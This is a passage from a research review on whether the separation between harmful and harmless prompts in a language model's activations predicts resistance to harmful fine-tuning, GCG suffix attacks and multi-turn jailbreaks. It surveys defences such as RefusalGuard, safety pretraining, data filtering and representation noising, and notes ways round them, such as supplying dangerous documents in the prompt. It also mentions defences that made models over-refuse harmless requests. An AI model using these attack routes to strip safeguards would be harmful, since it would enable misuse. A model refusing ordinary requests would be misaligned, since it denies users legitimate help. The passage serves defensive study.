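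Their patching result supports this account less than it seems to. When they replaced the final layer's activation with the safe model's, the refusal word regained 96.9% of its lead. But the model computes the scores for its first word almost directly from that activation, so this patch would restore most of the lead wherever in the model the damage began. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* uses the equivalent patch only as an upper limit for comparison with patches at earlier layers.

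Guo and colleagues also found that refusal was easy to recover. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. Starting the reply with an apology lowered it from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra safety examples. They argue that such small repairs could work only if the model still recognised harm. However, an apology would also push a model towards refusing harmless requests, and ten examples of refusal might teach it to refuse too broadly. The benchmarks they used on the recovered models cover knowledge, reading and science questions, so they would not reveal this over-refusal. Testing the recovered models on harmless requests that sound harmful would show whether they could still tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

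### Protecting the refusal directions

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, followed the strength of refusal during training instead of separability. They identified a small set of directions that mediate refusal in the original model and measured how much of each harmful prompt's activation lay along them. If the columns of a matrix B are these directions, at right angles and of length one, the measure is

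‖Bᵀh‖,

the length of the part of the activation h that lies in the refusal subspace. As fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B went on, this quantity fell from 1.00 to 0.68 relative to its starting value, while attack success rose from 7% to 41%.

This shift is consistent with the finding that harmful and harmless prompts remain separable after fine-tuning. The measure covers only harmful prompts, so harmless ones may have shifted too, leaving the gap intact. The shift also fits the frozen-probe result, in which harmful prompts moved towards the harmless side but mostly kept their rank.

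Asif and Amiri then tried to prevent the fall. Their method leaves the model's weights alone and learns small edits to its activations. If an edit changes h to h′, the training loss includes the penalty

λ‖Bᵀ(h′ − h)‖²,

so the edits can move freely in most directions but pay a price for moving along the refusal directions. Raising λ made the model safer at a small cost to its other abilities.

| Penalty strength λ | Refusal strength | Attack success | Task performance |
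|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 41% | 0.781 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 17% | 0.776 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 12% | 0.772 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 7% | 0.749 |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation during training, because the researchers changed how far activations could move along these directions and attack success changed too. A penalty on an equal number of random directions would be a useful control, since any restriction might slow the loss of refusal. The method also worked with harmless data. After Llama was fine-tuned on school math problems, attack success on three benchmarks was 34% to 39% with LoRA and 3.5% to 5% with RefusalGuard. Math accuracy was 81% with LoRA and 79% with RefusalGuard.

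These results support preserving refusal itself, because the penalty applies to the refusal directions and not to the gap between harmful and harmless prompts. If a developer preserved only a high AUROC, both groups of prompts could still drift away from the region where the model refuses.

### How harmless training can reach safety-critical weights

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask why learning mathematics should affect safety. Their theory is about a model's weights, not its activations. If safety is sensitive to changes in only d of the n directions in which the weights can move, a random update would put about d/n of its squared length into those directions, a tiny share when n is in the billions. On this reasoning, harmless fine-tuning should almost never damage safety.

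Springer and colleagues argue that the reasoning fails because fine-tuning follows a curved path. A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Both start at zero. Safety depends only on b, and moving b away from zero costs λb²/2. Fine-tuning tries to minimise

−a − cab,

where c is a constant. At the start, only a change in a lowers this loss, so training seems to leave safety alone. But once a has grown, changing b helps too. After a short training time t,

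a ≈ t and b ≈ ct²/2,

and the loss of safety is about λc²t⁴/8. This is negligible at first but grows sixteenfold each time t doubles. A safeguard that checked only the initial direction of training would find nothing wrong.

Springer and colleagues prove a fourth-power law of this kind for the early stage of fine-tuning. It applies if safety depends on a few sensitive directions, the initial update nearly avoids them, and the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them strongly enough. The damage they describe as inevitable is so only when all three conditions hold. They confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions in real models, but did not measure the bending (c in the toy model) because calculating it takes too much computation. The theory therefore explains how harmless training could erode safety, but does not show that this happens in a particular chatbot.

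Guo and colleagues measured sensitivity in a similar way and found that it rose 11.2-fold in part of the final layer after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for a science-question task. They interpret this as damage to the route from recognition to refusal. But their measure depends on how strongly the model's weights would have to be pushed to make a given refusal more likely, and a model that already gives that refusal with near certainty needs almost no push. The measure may therefore have risen because the model had stopped refusing, in which case the rise reflects the damage but doesn't explain it.

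To test their account, Springer and colleagues calculated how far each fine-tuning run moved the weights in safety-sensitive directions, using seven datasets and two models of up to three billion parameters. When they trained all the weights, this overlap score was higher for most of the datasets that damaged safety than for those that did less harm. One exception was a selection of Alpaca examples that damaged safety without a clearly higher score. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

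A developer could use the overlap score to identify a risky dataset before testing the model's replies. But the calculation uses the actual change in weights, so the developer has to fine-tune the model first. The score also compares datasets for a given model, rather than comparing how fragile different models are.

### Predicting fragility before fine-tuning

*Skin-Deep* attempts the harder task of scoring a model's fragility from its activations before any fine-tuning. (Borah and colleagues' Alignment Quality Index fell after ordinary fine-tuning, but they measured that fall afterwards.) At each layer ℓ of a model with L layers, the researchers find a direction along which activations vary much more in the aligned model than in its base model. They measure the gap d between harmful and harmless prompts along it, in standard deviations. They also measure c, the absolute cosine between this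 direction and the refusal direction. The fragility score adds up

(ℓ/L) × |d| × (1 − c)

over all layers, so later layers count for more.

Cleaner separation raises the score when the other terms are held fixed. *Skin-Deep* therefore treats separation that lies away from the refusal direction as a sign of fragility, which is the opposite of the view that cleaner separation indicates a safer model.

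The researchers fine-tuned seven models with LoRA on up to 200 harmless Alpaca examples. At 200 examples, six complied with every harmful test request, while Gemma-2-9B complied with 68% on average. Gemma also had the lowest fragility score. Separation alone would not have identified it as the most resistant model, because its gap on held-out prompts (2.88 standard deviations) was third among the four main models, which ranged from 2.71 to 3.23. Its fragility score was low mainly because its separating direction overlapped more with the refusal direction.

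This is very limited support for the score. Only five of the seven models were safe to begin with, so a score unrelated to fragility would have had a one-in-five chance of ranking the sole exception lowest. Gemma also reached full compliance at some smaller training sizes, so its advantage depends on the training size at which the comparison stops. The researchers say the result is not a calibrated forecast.

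Four of the models that *Skin-Deep* scored also appear in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, which allows a rough check with harmful training data. The last column gives the smallest tested number of harmful examples that cut refusal to 20% or less.

| Model | Peak separation (standard deviations) | Fragility score | Refusal before training | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.44 | 1.60 | 92–96% | 5 |
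| Yi-1.5-9B | 3.08 | 0.96 | 91–93% | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.28 | 1.90 | 97–99% | 10 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 3.93 | 2.29 | 99–100% | 25 |

(For Qwen, 10 examples were enough in two of three runs.)

The fragility score gets the order backwards, since the two models with the highest scores resisted fine-tuning longest. This does not refute the score for the harmless data it was designed for, because harmful and harmless training may affect different weaknesses. Peak separation predicts the order better, since the models with the widest gaps needed the most harmful examples. We would expect this if clean separation protected a model or occurred alongside something else that did. With four models and a tie, though, an unrelated measure would produce this pattern one time in twelve. The models that refused most often at the start also resisted longest, so a simple behavioural test would have worked about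 as well here.

In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B both had an AUROC of about 0.967, averaged over four depths, but they differed in how well they resisted fine-tuning. Five harmful examples removed almost all of Llama's refusals, while OLMo still refused more than 20% of harmful requests after ten examples and lost most of its refusals only at 25. OLMo had refused at least 99% of the requests before training. But initial refusal is not a reliable predictor either, because Guo and colleagues' version with 256 extra safety examples started at 0% attack success and ended up the least safe of the three. To show that separability helps predict resistance, researchers would have to measure it in many models, fine-tune them all in the same way, and find that it improves on predictions from refusal rates alone.

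## What happens when training changes what models learn about harm

Sam and colleagues pretrained several models in the same way, changing only what the models learned about harm, and measured separability and attack success in each one. This is better than comparing finished chatbots, which differ in so many ways that a comparison can't isolate the effect of separability.

### Adding safety data at different points in pretraining

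Their safety data came from an earlier project, *Safety Pretraining*, in which Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) graded web text for harm from 0 to 5 and used language models to rewrite the harmful parts. The researchers gave text graded 1 to 3 an educational frame. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child the racism behind it. They turned the worst text, graded 4 or 5, into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses, and then turned those dialogues into articles about ethics.

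They also inserted a warning tag, a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content", at about 5% of the positions in harmful text and nowhere in safe text. A model that gives the tag a high probability has therefore in effect classified the preceding text as harmful.

A decoding method called SafeBeam uses the tag while the model writes a reply. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial replies, extends each one with likely next tokens and keeps the most probable results. Before selecting the most probable results, SafeBeam checks how probable the tag is as the next token of each extended reply and discards the half with the highest values. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 4%, 3%, 0.5% and 0.2%, it discards the first two, even if they are the most probable replies. Because SafeBeam only compares the candidates with each other, it still keeps two when all four are harmful.

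Sam and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced the safety data at the start (0%), after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or not at all (the 100% condition). Until then, the models trained only on safe text. The researchers ran the experiment both with and without the tags. They then gave all the models the same instruction training, which included some refusals, and later fine-tuned them on school mathematics.

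To measure separability, the researchers trained linear probes on the final layer's activation at the last token, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe web documents labeled by GPT-4o-mini. Separation was cleaner when the researchers introduced the safety data earlier in training, and cleanest in the model that had the tags from the start. Without the tags, timing made only a slight difference.

The safest starting point depended on how the model produced its replies. In ordinary decoding, the model picked each token at random from the ten most probable ones.

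| Test | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The model with the cleanest separation was the safest in three of the four tests under SafeBeam and in none under ordinary decoding. A developer who picked the model with the best separability and deployed it with ordinary decoding would have made the wrong choice in most of the tests.

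### Why separation went with SafeBeam

The tags probably explain much of this pattern. Suppose that, given the text so far, there is a probability q that the document is harmful. Tags fill 5% of the positions in harmful text and none in safe text, so the best prediction for the tag is

0.05 × q.

A language model scores next tokens with weighted sums of its final activation, so it can predict the tag well only if its estimate of harm can be recovered from that activation by a weighted sum. The researchers used probes to look for this kind of information at the same layer. SafeBeam also depends on it, because it ranks partial replies by the probability of the tag.

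Training on the tags should therefore improve both the probe's score and SafeBeam's choices. Ordinary decoding doesn't use the tags, so predicting them better won't necessarily change what the model writes. SafeBeam is like the external checks on harmfulness signals described earlier, because it acts on the model's recognition of harm whether or not the model would have refused.

The GCG result fits this account less well. Under SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted the optimised suffixes much better than the one that started at 0%, although their separation was less clean. Sam and colleagues call this surprising. The suffixes may have disrupted the tag prediction more in the 0% model, and probes on ordinary web documents would not detect that. The attack optimised each suffix only to make the model begin with "Sure", so an attacker who also tried to keep the tag's probability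 low might do better against all the models.

The 0% model's advantage under SafeBeam may also come partly from general caution. With SafeBeam, the models that got safety data earlier refused slightly more harmless requests, although a larger share of the answers they did give were helpful. With ordinary decoding, they refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

### How much four start times can show

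Four start times give very little statistical evidence. Even if separability and robustness were unrelated, the four models would rank in the same order on both one time in 24. The table mostly concerns which model ranked first, and that would match by chance one time in four. The first three SafeBeam results also come from successive stages of the same models, so they are not independent.

The models differed in how much safety data they saw as well as when they saw it. The 0% model trained on the mixture that included safety data for all 600 billion tokens, the 20% model for 480 billion, the 60% model for 240 billion and the last model for none. Separation rose with each increase in the amount, so it may have nothing to do with timing. Sam and colleagues point out that robustness did not rise steadily with the amount, which suggests timing matters at least for robustness.

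The reported variation comes from resampling replies and retraining probes, and it doesn't include random differences between pretraining runs. Those differences can matter, since Chang and colleagues found that models from separate runs on the same data often had different weaknesses.

The probes and the tags also relied on the same grading scheme, applied to the same kind of web text, so a high probe score may mainly show that the model had learned the grading scheme. A model could correctly grade a web page that describes a terrorist attack without recognising a request for help with one. Probes trained and tested on requests would have matched the attacks on the model better.

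### Leaving harmful text out

The 100% condition raises the question of whether a model needs to see harmful text at all. Maini and colleagues tested this by adding their data in stages. The table shows attack success after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a grade of 0 | 43.8% |
| Grade 0 and rewritten text | 33.6% |
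| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with articles about ethics | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. But they did not measure what each model recognised, and much of the later improvement could come from learning to refuse. The refusal dialogues lowered attack success by 8.5 points and the articles by 5.1, although the researchers say the articles brought the largest gain.

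Adding the tags to all of this lowered attack success to about 8%, compared with about 30% for a model that had standard pretraining and was given the tags only during instruction training. The researchers conclude that the tags have to come early. But the 8% model also seems to have been trained on the rewritten text, refusals and articles, which alone had lowered the rate to 20%, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the timing of the tags.

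### Learning from toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for exposure to toxic text in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They argue that a model trained on plenty of it represents toxicity more cleanly, which makes the model's toxicity easier to control afterwards. If they are right, cleaner separation should lead to better control, at least when a developer steers the model's activations.

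The argument starts from the fact that a network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature,

max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a feature's direction with length one. If toxicity's direction overlaps heavily with another, steering a model away from toxicity also disturbs something unrelated.

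In a toy network with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, the researchers varied how often one group of features appeared in training. When the group was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As it became more common, its entanglement fell towards the average for the rest, around 0.8.

They then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of offensive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. With 25% of the data from 4chan, the probes' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than in the clean model, but more heads had unusually high accuracy, and steering uses those heads.

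The next table shows what happened when they steered 30 heads away from toxicity. ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts are collections of text openings that tend to draw out toxic replies. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. The loss measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so a rise means steering has damaged the model.

| Pretraining data | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
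|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic text was the more toxic of the two. With weak steering, it did better on ToxiGen than the clean model did at any steering strength, and its loss barely rose. With stronger steering, its advantage was less consistent. At a loss of about 2.85 to 2.88, it was clearly better than the clean model on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

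The results with DPO, the preference-training method described earlier, are more convincing because they don't depend on steering and came with almost no increase in loss. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the model trained with 10% toxic data. The difference was much smaller after ordinary fine-tuning (39.3 against 37.6).

However, toxicity after steering was lowest when the share of 4chan data was 10% and then rose again, even though the models' ability to detect toxic text kept improving as the share rose to 25%. A developer who chose the model that was best at detecting toxicity would therefore have chosen one that was more toxic after steering than the 10% model.

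Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, using 200 harmful requests. Without steering, attack success was 80% for the clean model and 82% for the one with 10% toxic data. Strong steering lowered the rates to 46% and 38.5%. The 7.5-point difference is only about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two sets of attacks as independent. Strong steering also damaged the toxic-data model's general ability more (its loss was 3.23, against 2.88 for the clean model), so that model may have been worse at writing a coherent harmful answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a cleaner representation of toxicity protects against jailbreaks.

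### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Deep Ignorance*, and it worked well. They wanted models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. For safety, they used specialised but fairly harmless biology as a substitute topic. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. The stricter version removed all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase of training and put back those it judged harmless.

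The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the targeted biology, and no better than guessing in one format. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models given the best existing safeguards after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

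The protection failed when the researchers put the information in the prompt. On a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when they could read a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Someone who has the right documents, or who connects the model to a search tool, can get around the filter without changing the model. Filtering may also miss dangers that no single document contains. *Beyond Safe Data*, by Li, Tang and colleagues, warns that models can combine harmless-looking knowledge into unsafe behaviour. Their method inserts short comments on safety into the pretraining text so that the model learns to monitor what it has just read.

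### Recognising a request and being able to fulfil it

These results seem to conflict, because filtering made Maini and colleagues' model less safe and O'Brien and colleagues' models much harder to misuse. The conflict mostly disappears once we separate recognising a harmful request from knowing how to fulfil it. If r is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and s is the share of its other replies that would actually help someone do harm, then the share of requests that get useful harmful help is

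(1 − r) × s.

Separability affects r at most, because recognizing harmful content can help a model refuse. Filtering out knowledge lowers s. The invented numbers below illustrate how differently the two kinds of protection behave.

| Model | Refuses (r) | Other replies that would help (s) | Useful harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 98% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Unfiltered, after an attack removes refusal | 0% | 80% | 80% |
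| Filtered, after the same attack | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Filtered, after the attack and with documents in the prompt | 0% | 70% | 70% |

The second and third models might separate harmful from harmless requests equally well, because a model can still separate them after it stops refusing. A probe would then score the same on both models, even though one is sixteen times as useful to an attacker as the other.

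O'Brien and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the conflicting results, though only as a hypothesis. They suggest that exposure to bad data may help with propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply, which don't require precise knowledge. A model can write an insult with words it learned from polite text, so filtering does little to lower s. Detailed laboratory knowledge comes from a small set of documents, and a model that isn't trained on them can't easily make up for the gap. The researchers did not give their models instruction training or test whether the models would refuse dangerous requests, so the experiments provide evidence about s but not r.

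*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares two ways of filtering medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of the training data for models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Some models were trained without the documents a classifier had flagged as medical, while others were trained on those documents with the medical tokens blanked out. Blanking out tokens worked better. It left the largest model as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one thirtieth for removing whole documents.

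Yet linear probes distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well in the filtered models as in an unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on blanked-out text refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

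Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models were separating familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This would explain why their results differ from those on toxicity, since toxic text consists largely of words that a model has seen elsewhere. It also fits a further test, in which the filtered models' probes could identify medical text but did poorly at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease.

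Clean separation can therefore come from gaps in what a model has learned. A model with such gaps could refuse everything in a forbidden field, which may be good enough for some purposes, but it would probably be poor at telling a question about how vaccines work from one about how to make a virus more dangerous, because both would be unfamiliar. To find out whether a filtered model detects harm as well as unfamiliarity, researchers would need to test it on harmful and harmless requests from the same field.

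### Removing harmful information from activations

Filtering requires pretraining a new model. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to remove harmful information from an existing one, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their method, which they describe in *Representation Noising*, trains the model with the loss

L_harmless + α × L_noise − β × L_harmful.

L_harmless preserves the model's predictions of harmless text. L_noise is smallest when the activations for harmful text look like random noise. The minus sign in front of L_harmful means training makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers.

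The researchers then fine-tuned the model on harmful questions and answers. A classifier scored its replies from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. These are the results at the lowest of the three learning rates they tried.

| Version of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before the attack | After 1,000 examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Extra safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
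| The loss without L_noise | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| The full loss | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Only the full loss protected the model against the larger attack. Rosati and colleagues found that linear probes were significantly less accurate at telling harmful text from harmless text in a model trained with an earlier version of this loss than in the original model or the one trained without L_noise. In this comparison, the model with weaker separation was more robust, the opposite of what we would expect if cleaner separation made models harder to attack.

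The method doesn't need to remove the distinction between harmful and harmless text, though. Suppose a model processes two harmless and two harmful texts, and gives each its own activation. If training makes the two harmful activations identical, the model can no longer tell the harmful texts apart, so it can't give each one a suitable answer. A probe could still correctly label all four texts as harmful or harmless, provided the shared activation differs from the harmless ones. The noise term makes harmful texts harder to tell apart because it pushes them all towards the same random distribution.

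Rosati and colleagues' plots of the last layer are partly consistent with this. Harmful and harmless texts remained separable along one of the two main axes, but the harmful texts moved much closer together. The loss of detail among harmful texts may therefore explain the protection better than the drop in probe accuracy does. We can't tell from this experiment, because both changes happened together.

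Higher learning rates and more data could still defeat the protection, as could harmful questions from a different dataset. The protection did not change the model's resistance to attacks through the prompt, so the weaker separation accompanied robustness to only one kind of attack.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with a related defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations for harmful text point at right angles to the original ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models unchanged. However, circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which filtering could not do. The two defences worked well together against most attacks, but failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents containing the dangerous information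 in the prompt.

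## Causal tests that would settle the question

The experiments described so far usually changed separation together with something else, such as the amount of safety data or the model's tendency to refuse, so it is hard to tell what separation does by itself. People who think separability matters for safety also make different claims. One is that a model uses the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts when it refuses. A stronger claim is that increasing separation, with nothing else changed, makes a model more robust. The most practical claim is that separation scores predict how robust an untested model will be. These claims need different tests because a model could use the direction without benefiting from a wider gap, and separation could predict robustness without causing it.

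### Removing the direction

If a model relies on a direction to refuse, removing that direction should disrupt its refusals. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed this kind of test on BERT, a model that predicts words in a sentence. They trained a linear probe to detect a property such as part of speech, then removed from BERT's activations the directions the probe used. They repeated this with new probes until none did noticeably better than guessing, then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

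Deleting anything can damage a model, so they also deleted equally many random directions for comparison. BERT got about 94% of words right before any deletion. (It could see the words in this version of the task, which explains the high score.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words right, random deletion | Words right, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
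| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |

Deleting part-of-speech information did far more damage than deleting random directions, which suggests that BERT used it. The probe also detected the starts of phrases well (always giving the more common answer would have scored 59%), but deleting that information did no harm when the words were visible. When the words were hidden, as in BERT's training, deleting it lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for random directions.

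The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting random dimensions did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the deleted property back as an extra input and retrained the part of the model that predicts words. This raised accuracy for grammatical relations to only 73.8%, so the deletion had removed other information too.

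A gentler method is available. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, as measured by standard training losses, exactly when all classes have the same average activation. With only two classes, harmful and harmless, removing one direction is enough. Let δ be the difference between the two averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how activations vary. For two classes, the LEACE formula simplifies to

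h′ = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction is a score for how harmful an activation looks, with less weight on directions that vary a lot for other reasons. The average scores of the two classes differ by exactly 1, so subtracting the score times δ makes their average activations equal. Ablating the difference-of-means direction also makes the averages equal, but LEACE does it with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations.

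The choice of method affects the conclusions. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, 20 rounds of the older procedure removed 360 dimensions and still left part of speech detectable, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The older procedure did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so a researcher would have drawn different conclusions about where BERT uses part of speech.

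Later layers may reconstruct a deleted property from other information, so the researchers also erased part-of-speech information at every layer. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model relies on part of speech.

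To apply this test to refusal, researchers would erase the harmfulness direction at every layer, in both the prompt and the reply, and then measure the gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests. Either rate alone could mislead, because erasure gives both kinds of request the same average activation, which might make the model refuse everything or nothing. Suppose a model refuses 96% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones. The model probably relied on what the researchers erased if these rates change to 50% and 45%, but probably didn't if they only change to 95% and 5%.

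The researchers would also need to check the model's general ability and compare the result with removing a random direction. A single random direction is a weak control because it usually carries very little information in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A stronger control would be to erase an unrelated distinction of similar size, such as the one between questions and commands.

### What removal can get wrong

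Removal may be incomplete. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still have an informative AUROC after the averages for harmful and harmless prompts match. Suppose all harmless prompts score 0 on some axis, while 90% of harmful prompts score 1 and 10% score −9. Both averages are 0, but a random harmful prompt outscores a random harmless one 90% of the time. Researchers should train new probes after the erasure, including non-linear ones, and check their AUROC on held-out prompts.

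Completely removing information at one place in the model can still leave refusals unchanged. Barez and colleagues note that unchanged performance does not show that the information is unused, since redundant representations or other pathways may preserve the behaviour.

Removal may also delete too much. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained a classifier to detect number words in sentences, using training data that gave it no reason to rely on sentence length. They then removed length by the same repeated deletion used in amnesic probing. The classifier's accuracy should not have changed, since it did not use length, but it eventually fell to chance (50%). It fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used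 length. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because partway through the removal the classifier was more sensitive to length than at the start.

Kumar and colleagues explain this by proving that a probe can use correlated features even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the correlated features too. Refusal is an especially difficult case because harmfulness and refusal occur together on almost all ordinary prompts.

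The earlier two-feature model, in which t encodes the topic and r controls refusal, shows that LEACE does not avoid this problem. The harmful and harmless averages differ by (2, 2), so LEACE erases both entries. The gap in refusal rates disappears, even though t never affected refusal. Researchers could avoid this by estimating the direction from harmful and harmless requests, with equal numbers of refused and accepted requests in each group. The averages would then differ by (2, 0). Erasing that difference would leave r intact and correctly show that the model doesn't use t.

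Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on a model known not to use the property being removed. For refusal, researchers could train a model to refuse all questions about gardening and then erase harmfulness. If the model stopped refusing gardening questions, the erasure would be removing more than harmfulness.

### What steering and patching leave open

Steering shows that a direction can affect refusal, but the model may not normally rely on it. Suppose a model refuses when

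r + max(0, t − 3)

is above zero, and both r and t are −1 on harmless prompts and +1 on harmful ones. The second term is then always zero, so t has no effect on ordinary prompts. But adding 6 to t on a harmless prompt raises the total from −1 to 1, and the model refuses. Kwon's restoration of refusals under a prefix attack has the same limitation, since adding harmfulness can produce refusals whether or not the model normally gets them that way.

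Keeping interventions within the normal range helps. In this example, raising t only to +1, its value on a real harmful prompt, would have no effect. Barez and colleagues add that steering may alter several features at once, and that a direction found on one set of prompts may not work on another.

Activation patching uses values from real prompts, but patching along a single direction can also mislead, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows. Suppose part of a model has an activation with two entries, u and s. The entry u is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, but no later layer uses it. The entry s is 0 for every prompt, but later layers would make the model refuse if it reached 1. Another part of the model produces its usual refusals.

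Suppose we now patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1), copying only that component from a harmful prompt into a harmless one. The harmless activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model refuses. The diagonal separates the prompts perfectly and patching it changes behaviour, yet it plays no part in normal refusals. The patch turns part of the prompts' difference in u into a change in s, which triggers the refusal. Patching u alone would not change behaviour, and neither would patching s alone, because s has the same value in both prompts.

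Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in a language model that had to complete a sentence with the right name. One layer contributed almost nothing to the task, but patching a direction inside it appeared to transfer information about the names. They argue that the risk is lower for the activations that pass from one layer to the next, which most studies of harmfulness use. They also suggest checking a direction against other evidence about how the model performs the task.

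Finding where a model stores something does not necessarily show where to change it, either. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that a standard method for editing facts in language models worked whether or not the edited weights contained the fact. Makelov and colleagues, who cite this result, explain it by saying that an edit can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Similarly, layer freezing failed against heavier harmful fine-tuning because changes in later layers overrode the frozen ones.

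### X-Boundary and its confounds

Testing whether separation causes robustness requires deliberately increasing separation. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu et al., 2025) did this to defend against multi-turn jailbreaks, which spread a harmful request over several messages. Earlier defences had made models refuse many harmless requests that sounded harmful, such as a question about how meth damages the body. The researchers suspected that these requests lay too close to harmful ones in activation space.

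Their training combines three losses. An erase loss applies circuit breaking, the defence described earlier, to harmful exchanges. A retain loss keeps the activations for harmless exchanges and for refusals close to their original values. The separation loss is

max(0, cos(h_refusal, h_harmless)),

where h_refusal comes from a refusal of a harmful request and h_harmless from a helpful answer to a harmless request that sounds harmful. The researchers used refusals here because they expected the other two losses to move harmful exchanges towards them.

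The table compares model versions trained with and without the separation loss on the same kinds of data. Each cell gives the average success rate of three multi-turn attacks, followed by the average refusal rate on four sets of harmless requests.

| Model | Original | Without separation loss | With separation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.2% / 9.4% | 8.5% / 19.8% | 9.2% / 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2% / 8.2% | 12.8% / 19.4% | 13.7% / 11.9% |
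| Mistral-7B | 53.2% / 12.1% | 19.2% / 28.2% | 14.5% / 19.8% |

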